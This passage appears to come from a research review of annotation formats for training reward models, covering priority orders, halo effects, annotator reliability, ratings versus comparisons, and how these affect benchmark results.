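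LORI's account fits how the allocation system works. The system offers livers to the sickest patients first, and clinicians may then decline an offer in the hope of a better match. The constant rate of 1.6 came from the form of the single-reward model, which could not represent a limit. A reward model for text could mislead its developer in the same way. But an allocation system and its clinicians made these decisions, and Hüyük and colleagues did not test LORI on annotators' labels of model outputs.

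### Priority over averages

Weights that rank every pair of outputs in the priority order still don't preserve that order in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm maximises the average score. Suppose one language model always writes answers rated 4, 1, 1 and 1 on four criteria, listed from highest to lowest priority. Under weights of 125:25:5:1, each answer scores 531. A second model writes some answers rated 4, 5, 5 and 5, which score 655, and others rated 3, 5, 5 and 5, which score 530. The second model has the higher average as long as fewer than 99.2% of its answers lose that point on the top criterion.

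For the first criterion to take priority when averages are compared too, the developer has to keep a separate score for each criterion. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out the theory, starting from expected utility theory, in which four axioms about choices between gambles guarantee that a person acts as if maximising the average of a single number. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms alone guarantee that a person acts as if maximising a list of averages, compared in order from the first.

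Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which one unsafe outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every completely safe one. This violates continuity, and two numbers are then enough to rank gambles. The person prefers the gamble with the higher probability of safety, and compares the expected quality of the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal.

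They extend this to sequences of decisions and show that much of the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning still holds. There is always a policy that is best from every starting point and doesn't need to act at random. Neither property is guaranteed when the developer maximises one criterion subject to a limit on the average of another, as in Safe RLHF.

The Safety First axiom is difficult to apply to language models. A model that samples its words gives some probability to almost any text, including unsafe text, so two versions of it will hardly ever be exactly equally safe. Taken literally, the axiom would require choosing a useless model over an excellent one to reduce the chance of an unsafe answer from two in a billion to one in a billion. This is another form of Debreu's problem, because exact ties are so rare on a continuous scale that the second criterion almost never affects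 the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon. Their paper is purely theoretical, with no training algorithm or human data.

### Self-Priority Alignment

Huang, Wang and Zhang went further and trained language models on pairs in a strict order. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment (SPA), puts harmlessness or honesty first and helpfulness second, and it uses no human labels. It works as follows:

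1. The language model writes three or five varied answers to each of a few hundred prompts.
2. The same model rates every answer from 1 to 10 on both criteria.
3. It reads all the answers with their ratings, writes one improved answer and rates that too.
4. A filter drops the prompt unless the improved answer beats all the others on both criteria. A second filter drops prompts whose ratings vary too much or not at all.
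5. From the remaining answers, the researchers form pairs in which the preferred answer wins under the priority order and the ratings differ by a minimum amount in total.
6. They train the model on these pairs with a relative of DPO that corrects for length and gives more influence to pairs with a larger gap.

On test prompts from a safety dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's harmlessness score rose from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. On a harder safety dataset, harmlessness rose more, from 8.22 to 8.85, but helpfulness rose less, from 6.09 to 6.22. The model's general ability hardly changed.

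These results show less about priority orders than they seem to. The filter in step 4 keeps the improved answer out of conflict pairs, so conflicts can arise only between the original answers. Step 6 then gives many of those pairs little weight, because the weight depends on the difference between the two answers' total ratings. If one answer scores 8 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 6 and 7, both totals are 13 and the pair has no influence on training.

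Huang and colleagues also trained models on pairs chosen by a weighted sum. The model trained at 9:1 in favour of harmlessness was equally harmless (9.90) but less helpful (6.17 against 7.14). The rule for conflicts can't explain this difference, because on whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, a 9:1 sum picks the same winner as the strict order in every pair except a one-point lead against a nine-point deficit, where it gives a tie. The improved answers and the filtering are more likely explanations, and removing the filters lowered both scores by more than 0.1. The weighted-sum results were also erratic, with the 8:2 model less harmless than the 6:4 model.

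In SPA, people only checked the judge, GPT-4o. Two doctoral students and two undergraduates compared pairs of answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them in 76% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and criterion. SPA's preference labels contain the language model's rating errors but no human errors. Its results therefore can't show how well a strict priority order would work with annotators who misread the top criterion.

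## Do annotators follow the format they are given?

Each scheme assumes something about how annotators work. Separate ratings help only if annotators can judge correctness without letting clarity sway them. A priority order helps only if they stop at the first criterion on which the responses differ. An overall judgement is worth training on only if the same person would give it again. High agreement between annotators doesn't show that these conditions hold. Safe RLHF's annotators agreed more often on separate questions than on a combined one, but two people can give the same mark for correctness because the same good writing impressed them both.

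### Ratings that move together

Suppose response B reads so well that an annotator gives it a 4 for correctness instead of the 3 it deserves. The ratings are now 4, 4 and 2 for A and 4, 4 and 5 for B. This is no longer a conflict pair, and B wins under a strict priority order as well as on the average. A developer looking at the ratings later can't tell that A was more correct. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a general impression or one striking quality influences the ratings for everything else.

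For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators rate responses on the same five axes as HelpSteer, with at least three people rating each response. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that an axis rises and falls exactly with helpfulness, and 0 means no linear relation. The agreement figures are weighted Cohen's kappa.

| Axis | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement in HelpSteer2, first ratings | Agreement in HelpSteer2, final ratings |
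|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Correctness and helpfulness ratings are closely correlated (0.943). Predicting a response's helpfulness from its correctness would typically be off by about 0.4 points on the five-step scale.

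Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in correlation from 0.853 to newer models nearly always writing coherently (the average was 3.64 out of 4), so that accuracy decides how helpful a response is. That is plausible, but HelpSteer2 also averages the ratings of three annotators per response, where HelpSteer used one, and averaging reduces the random errors that weaken a correlation. The low correlation for verbosity is only weak evidence against a halo effect, because annotators who think a response is good have no reason to call it long.

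A correlation alone can't separate a halo from a real link. Write qₖ for the rating that a response deserves on criterion k, h for the annotator's general impression beyond what the response deserves, and eₖ for a random slip. The recorded rating is

tₖ = qₖ + h + eₖ

If the impression and the slips are unrelated to the true qualities and to each other, the covariance of two ratings, meaning how far they vary together, is

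cov(t₁, t₂) = cov(q₁, q₂) + var(h)

where var(h) is the variance of the impression. Suppose each rating has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.6. The two criteria may really go together that closely, with no halo at all. Or they may be unrelated, with the whole 0.6 coming from the annotators' impressions. For correctness and helpfulness, some real link is certain, since a wrong answer is seldom useful.

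### Measuring the halo

Researchers who study exam marking try to separate the two by looking at residuals. They fit a model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion, then subtract the prediction from the actual mark. Suppose the model predicts that a rater will give an essay 4 each for organisation, style and grammar. If the rater gives 5 for each, all three residuals are +1. A rater whose residuals keep rising and falling together across criteria is probably marking from a general impression.

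Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this to two sets of student essays that trained people had marked on several traits. The raw correlations between traits were high, at 0.54 to 0.74. The residual correlations were 0.00 to 0.07 for one set and 0.26 for the other, so most of the raw correlation seems to have been real, in that students who organise an essay well also tend to write good sentences.

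But the result depends heavily on whose marks go into the statistical model. When Sunkavalli added the marks of 11 language models, the residual correlations of the same human raters rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. This is probably because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from everybody's marks. With only two raters, much of a rater's general impression is counted as the essay's quality, but when the 11 language models are included, it is counted as the rater's own bias. A residual measure therefore needs a good independent estimate of quality, which three annotators per response can hardly provide.

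HelpSteer2 provides cruder evidence of the same kind. As a last step, Wang and colleagues dropped prompts on which the annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness naturally rose, from 0.706 to 0.791. Agreement on correctness rose almost as much, from 0.715 to 0.793, while agreement on verbosity barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.548. So annotators who disagreed about how helpful a response was also tended to disagree about how correct it was. Real differences between responses probably don't explain this, because these annotators were rating the same response. But it needn't be a halo effect, since an annotator who spots a false claim that the others missed should lower both ratings.

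An experiment by Hosking and colleagues gives firmer evidence. As an attention check, they sometimes showed annotators an answer that the same model had written to a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but on average they should have contained no more factual errors than the others, and annotators had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, but not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors.

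Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decided early that the answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Some may have felt that an answer to the wrong question is wrong. Either way, ratings on the factual criterion were affected by something they were supposed to exclude, while ratings on criteria that people can check at a glance were not. Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators would reduce the problem.

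It isn't clear whether language models blur criteria more than people do when rating. An older paper, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), suggests that they do. When GPT-4 scored news summaries on four qualities in a single output, its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Newer models did better in Sunkavalli's study, where none had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on the same essays. That comparison may favor the models, since their own marks dominated the estimate of each essay's quality, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. There is better evidence that scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces the halo, which fell from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models.

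### How much one rating is worth

The final agreement figures in HelpSteer2 cover only the ratings left after filtering, so they don't measure how well people agree overall. Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three closest to each other, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated the reliability of a single annotator's helpfulness rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the annotators. The estimate was 0.48 using all the annotators, so more than half of the variation did not come from the responses. It was 0.62 when comparing one annotator with the others, and 0.78 using only the three ratings that Wang and colleagues kept. The last figure is inflated because the selection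 favoured ratings that agreed.

Averaging helps. If one rating has reliability r and the annotators' errors are independent, the average of m ratings has reliability

r_m = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three annotators' ratings raises reliability from 0.48 to 0.73, or from 0.62 to 0.83. Averaging can't remove a halo effect that the annotators share, because an error that everyone makes looks like a property of the response.

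Correctness had nearly the same agreement as helpfulness, so its reliability is probably similar. Coherence looks much worse, with agreement of only 0.169 at first, partly because of how kappa is calculated. When almost every response deserves a 4, two annotators will often agree by chance, which kappa discounts. But the lack of variation is also a problem for a developer who wants to use coherence to settle conflicts, because annotators' mistakes are large compared with the real differences between responses.

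### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues found that annotators miss more errors in assertive answers, so halo effects aren't the only way one quality can affect the rating of another. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Other hidden instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 for each type of error.

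Crowdworkers missed fewer factual errors in answers with a cautious tone. They reported more errors in these answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. An annotator comparing a cautious answer with an ordinary one could therefore easily rank the less correct answer higher on correctness.

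The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but crowdworkers' estimates of those errors didn't change much. Crowdworkers also wrongly thought that confident and complex answers were less repetitive. Confidence also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), although this doesn't show whether confidence raised the scores or good answers sounded confident.

An answer that sounds more correct than it is has an especially good chance of winning under a strict priority order with correctness at the top, because one undeserved point can decide the comparison. Telling annotators to look facts up, as NVIDIA's guidelines did, protects against this only if they doubt a confident answer enough to check it.

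### Did annotators keep to the order?

NVIDIA's annotators had a written order of priority and explained every choice. Their explanations were about four sentences long, and the guidelines specified little about their content. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues took one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs and asked a language model, Nemotron-4 340B, a yes-or-no question about each axis, such as whether the explanation discussed the responses' correctness or completeness.

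By this count, 77.5% of the explanations discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. A keyword count gave much lower figures and put correctness ahead of helpfulness and verbosity just ahead of coherence. Both counts are consistent with annotators caring most about substance, but neither shows that they followed the order.

One reason is that the counts use the five rating axes, not the four criteria that the guidelines ranked. Instruction following, ranked first, and formatting, ranked third, have no counts of their own.

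A more basic problem is that a mention doesn't show which criterion determined the choice. One annotator might choose A and write that it is more accurate, though B is easier to read. Another might choose B and write that it contains a small error but is much easier to read. Each explanation counts once for correctness and once for coherence, but only the first annotator followed the order. An annotator who ignored the order and gave correctness a large weight would also produce much the same totals.

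Annotators seem to have understood correctness broadly, and probably judged it largely by how much a response covered. In the same analysis, 63.7% of the explanations discussed how informative the responses were, and only 16.0% discussed how truthful they were. This is consistent with the guidelines, which rank an incomplete answer as less correct. But a developer who put correctness second in order to discourage false statements may have ended up with a rule that mostly rewards fuller answers.

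The choices are more informative than the explanations. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness just before choosing between them. In 6,667 training pairs that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, the preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494, an equal rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. When the ratings differed, annotators preferred the response they had rated more helpful almost 98% of the time. Stronger preferences also went with larger differences in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found a gap of three or four points in 93.4% of the strong preferences.

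Annotators would produce this pattern if they ignored the order and picked the response they had just called more helpful, or if they used the order to decide what counts as helpful. Either way, the labels are close to an overall judgement, so when NVIDIA later put an overall helpfulness rating at the top of the list, it seems to have been describing what annotators were already doing.

A direct test would take pairs in which one response is rated higher for correctness and the other for coherence, and count how often annotators preferred the more correct one. HelpSteer2 has the ratings and choices needed to attempt this, but it has no separate rating for instruction following, the top criterion, so it's unclear whether the responses tied on it. Also, if there is a halo effect in the ratings, it will already have removed some of the conflict pairs from the data.

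### Comparing and rating

People use rating scales differently, so one expert's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons avoid this problem because each person only has to say which of two outputs is better. Three studies each collected both ratings and comparisons on the same kind of material. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 art experts judge Chinese paintings. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 lawyers judge legal documents written by a language model. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had crowdworkers judge news summaries.

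| Study | What people judged | Measure | Comparisons or rankings | Ratings or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings, on five dimensions | Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal documents | Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Steen and Markert | Coherence of summaries | Agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.43 | 0.22 |
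| Steen and Markert | Repetition in summaries | Agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In the art study, five experts judged each of three categories of painting. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same dimensions, with ties allowed. Comparisons produced higher agreement than scores on all five dimensions, with the largest difference for overall quality and artistic conception and the smallest for colour.

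The headline figures favour comparisons in one respect, because each expert gave a painting one score per dimension but compared it about 24 times, so slips in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. Zhao and colleagues therefore also turned the scores into implied choices on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly and on 28.7% when the choices came from scores. Comparisons kept their advantage, although the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them. Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, appeared in only 0.1% to 4.5% of sets of three, depending on the expert.

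The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on scores, or about seven hours and half an hour per expert. Comparisons took longer mainly because the experts had to view 9,180 pairs but only 750 single paintings.

The money might have been better spent on collecting more scores. Two experts' rankings correlated at 0.739 on average when they came from comparisons and at 0.621 when they came from scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two experts' scores would give a reliability of about 0.77, slightly better than one expert's comparisons, for less than an hour of work in total. This is only an estimate, and it treats the experts as interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues could also have saved time by using fewer pairs. When they tested different numbers of pairs using a language model's judgements, the ranking had almost settled at a number well below the one they chose.

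JudgmentBench gave a more lopsided result. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. They asked it for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a detailed list of criteria written by legal experts, or compared them in pairs. The median time per judgement was 1.9 minutes for comparing and 4.7 minutes for scoring.

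Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements for each task. The pooled comparisons almost always put the three levels in the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with only 0.150 for the scores. That gap looks much bigger than the one between 66.9% and 54.2% because pooling magnifies small differences. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

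The scores did badly mainly because the criteria seldom distinguished between the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that documents of different quality earned on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better document usually earned more. The lawyers could apply the criteria correctly and still miss the difference between a good document and an excellent one if both covered the required points but the excellent one reasoned more deeply. Other criteria might have distinguished between them better.

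Length complicates the result, because the better documents were also longer. For 300 comparisons, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document to reverse which one was longer and asked lawyers to choose again. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. If that share held for all the comparisons, they would have been right about 56% of the time without length, not much more often than the scores. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal document can cover more exceptions and may really be better, but quick comparisons are fast partly because length is easy to see.

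Comparisons can fail when the items barely differ on the criterion. In the summarisation study, Steen and Markert had crowdworkers either score each of five summaries of an article from 1 to 7 or rank all five from best to worst. Ranking was more reliable than scoring for coherence, on which the summaries differed a good deal. But most summaries hardly repeated themselves, so most scores for repetition were 7. Crowdworkers who had to rank the summaries on repetition without ties often chose arbitrarily, and some complained that it was difficult.

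The same thing would happen with coherence in HelpSteer2. Coherence scores there average 3.64 out of 4, so an annotator who had to say which of two responses was more coherent would often be guessing. A scale lets annotators record that two responses are equally good, and a priority order moves to the next criterion only after such a tie.

None of these studies settles whether to ask one question or several. The art experts and the crowdworkers judged one dimension at a time in both formats, so their results support comparing on each criterion as much as comparing overall. JudgmentBench tested an overall comparison against scores on separate criteria, so it can't show whether the difference came from comparing instead of scoring or from asking one question instead of several.

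### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often lack the stable opinions that all of this assumes they have. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, they found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

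They also looked at PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They picked out 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 and sorted them by probable cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference to express. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another four cases looked like careless mistakes, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

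The remaining 14 matter most for conflict pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues call them constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One annotator gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer is balanced but also evasive, and the annotator may have thought of its balance the first time and its evasiveness the second.

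Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because they carry no information. Constructed preferences carry some, so they recommend keeping them, interpreting them cautiously and improving how the question is asked. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on.

Ghafouri and colleagues' classification is less objective than it looks from the numbers. They distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, so it is unsurprising that they classified all the inconsistent ratings of routine content as non-attitudes. The 44 cases also can't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers chose them for being contradictory.

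Removing inconsistent annotators is also risky. In PluriHarms, it changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. But an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for harsh raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

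Consistency tests also miss annotators who reliably apply the wrong standard. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all. A written priority order can also make labels consistent without showing what the annotator prefers. If the guidelines had put directness before balance, the annotator would have rated the answer about Kanye West low both times. Those ratings would reflect the guideline writers' preference, and the annotator might still not have one.

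## Does the format change the reward model?

Differences between labelling formats matter to a developer only if they affect the reward model. Training on thousands of labels averages out many individual mistakes, so two formats whose labels differ on individual pairs could still produce similar reward models. To test this, a developer needs labels in both formats for the same outputs.

### NVIDIA's matched experiment

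Wang and colleagues ran such a test in October 2024 with HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators rated both responses on HelpSteer's five axes, then made a graded choice between them using the written priority order.

Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the pairs because the annotators' choices differed widely, and another 22% because the average choice rounded to no preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

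They trained regression reward models on the ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the choices. Besides the regular Bradley-Terry loss, they tried the margin loss that Meta had used for Llama 2 and a new scaled loss. With m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", these two are

margin: L = −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) − m)

scaled: L = −m · log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

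| Annotators' choice | Model's score for the preferred response | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 point ahead | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Much better | 1 point ahead | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Much better | 3 points behind | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is high in the second row even though the model has picked the right winner. The scaled loss is lower there and higher in the third row, where the model is badly wrong.

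Wang and colleagues also expected the scaled loss to be less affected by annotators' mistakes, because people are more often wrong about slight preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some support for this. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, and they picked the same side again for 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. With 75 comparisons in total, the gap could be due to chance.

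All of NVIDIA's reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. NVIDIA tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses with a known winner, in four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal with compliance, and Reasoning pairs correct with incorrect mathematics or code. The overall score is the average accuracy over the four categories.

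| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five axes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
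| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format and the training method don't matter much, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Regular Bradley-Terry, which discards the strength of the preference, scored 1.2 points lower than the scaled version.

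The two kinds of label also complement each other. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Two responses can both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale without being equally good. Preference labels can capture that difference, which probably explains why the model trained on ratings and then on choices did best. The reverse order didn't help. A helpfulness regression model that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored only 92.2.

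Wang and colleagues also trained models to write out an annotator's explanation before naming the winner. The best of these scored 88.1, while a model trained in the same setup to name only the winner scored 90.0. Explanations may help people audit the labels, but they didn't make the predictions more accurate in this small dataset.

### What the comparison leaves open

Helpfulness is itself an overall judgement, so comparing 93.0 with 92.7 mainly tests an overall rating against an overall choice. It can't show whether separate ratings are better than a priority order.

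The five-axis model is more relevant, but Wang and colleagues had to combine its five predictions into one score. They tried every set of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and picked the one that did best on RewardBench itself. Despite this advantage, the model scored 0.6 points lower than the helpfulness-only model. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of every reward model, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

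Differences this small are hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, the best model in the table fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger change than the gap between the two formats. Cleaning the labels had a greater effect. The same model scored 92.3 without either the filter for widely differing choices or the selection of the three most similar ones. This result is more useful to a developer with a limited budget than the comparison of formats.

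Annotators may also have made their choices match the ratings they had just given. The choices might have been different if they had come before the ratings, or if other people had made them.

The training sets also differed slightly. The Bradley-Terry models were trained without the 22% of pairs on which the average choice rounded to zero, while the regression models could learn from both responses in those pairs. Annotators had no tie option, so they disagreed about the winner in these pairs. Pairs like A and B would be excluded if some annotators cared more about correctness and others more about clarity. This exclusion therefore probably removed many of the conflict pairs on which the choice of format matters most.

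The loss and the length of training also changed with the format. The regression models went through their data twice and the Bradley-Terry models once. In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues used the same scaled loss for both formats to continue training the helpfulness regression model, which had scored 93.0. The new score was 92.9 with pairs made from the helpfulness ratings and 93.7 with the annotators' own choices.

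Of the reward-model experiments, this one comes closest to varying only the format, but it favours the choices because the starting model had already learned the helpfulness ratings. Pairs made from the same ratings could therefore teach it little. The result shows that choices add something to ratings, but not which format a developer should buy if they can afford only one.

A similar experiment with DPO avoids this problem, because both models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and used the same loss.

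| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Annotators' choices | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

The choices led by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena Hard, more than sampling error would easily explain. The format, or the different filtering that came with it, seems to have mattered a good deal here. Wang and colleagues take this as support for collecting choices when the training method needs them, which fits poorly with their conclusion that the format matters little.

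### Conflict pairs in the benchmark

An average over thousands of pairs can hide a large difference between reward models on the few pairs where the criteria conflict. Suppose 12% of a benchmark's pairs are conflict pairs, about the share that Li and colleagues found in HelpSteer on three criteria. If one reward model gets 80% of them right and another gets 60%, and the two do equally well on the rest, their overall scores differ by only 2.4 percentage points.

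RewardBench doesn't report conflict pairs separately. Its Safety category comes closest, because a refusal is safer while a compliant answer does what the user asked. But HelpSteer2 contains no unsafe content, so the Safety score of a reward model trained on it probably depends more on the language model it started from than on the annotation scheme.

The overall scores for regression on five axes and regular Bradley-Terry were only 0.9 points apart, but regression scored 5.2 points higher on Chat-Hard and 2.8 points lower on Reasoning. The format and the loss may have changed what these models were good at.

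The top RewardBench scores are also close to the maximum. NVIDIA's final model, a further refinement of the best one in the table, scored 94.1 and led more than 140 others. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 regression reward models scored above 90 on RewardBench's Chat category, including some with only about half a billion parameters. The category can't show which labels were better when almost every model scores that high.

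Part of the remaining gap depends on whether people or GPT-4 labelled the benchmark. On Chat-Hard, NVIDIA's final model trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 5.7 points. The difference was at most 2.2 points on the subsets labelled by people and 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

### Forty smaller models

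Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 language models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each one by regression on HelpSteer2's five axes and by regular Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. They chose the weights for combining the five predictions using held-out preference pairs rather than RewardBench.

Regression did better for 37 of the 40 models. Its average lead across all 40 was about 13 points, though the gap varied between models.

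| Starting model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.0 | 69.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |

Ahrabian and colleagues write that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, naming Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They suggest it might disappear at 70 billion parameters, which would match NVIDIA's result. Their own scores don't show this trend. Gemma 2 9B has an above-average gap, the largest model has the largest gap, and most of the smallest gaps are in very small models that did badly with either method.

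The Bradley-Terry models seem to have trained poorly. Many scored between 55 and 60, not far above the 50 expected from guessing, and Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with this method. These models also had less training data. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each and five ratings per response, or roughly 100,000 ratings. The preference data has fewer than 7,000 training pairs, and the regular loss uses only which response won in each pair.

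On this evidence, a developer with a small model and dataset could reasonably prefer ratings. The study can't show whether the advantage comes from rating instead of choosing, from having five criteria instead of one label, or from the more stable loss. Ahrabian and colleagues didn't train a helpfulness-only regression model or use the scaled loss, either of which would have narrowed the explanation.

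### Ratings and comparisons collected independently

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons independently, so annotators could not make their comparisons match ratings they had just given. Annotators either rated an answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with ties allowed. GPT-3.5 labelled a much larger set in the same two ways. All the answers came from Alpaca 7B, an early chat model.

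| Result of ratings against direct comparison | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% of the human-labelled pairs had opposite winners, but among those where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. The equivalent figure was about 2% in HelpSteer2, where the same annotators gave both labels in one session and NVIDIA filtered the results.

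Some of that 34% is ordinary disagreement between people. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The ratings and the comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time under the same scoring, so changing the format altered the label about as often as changing the annotator did.

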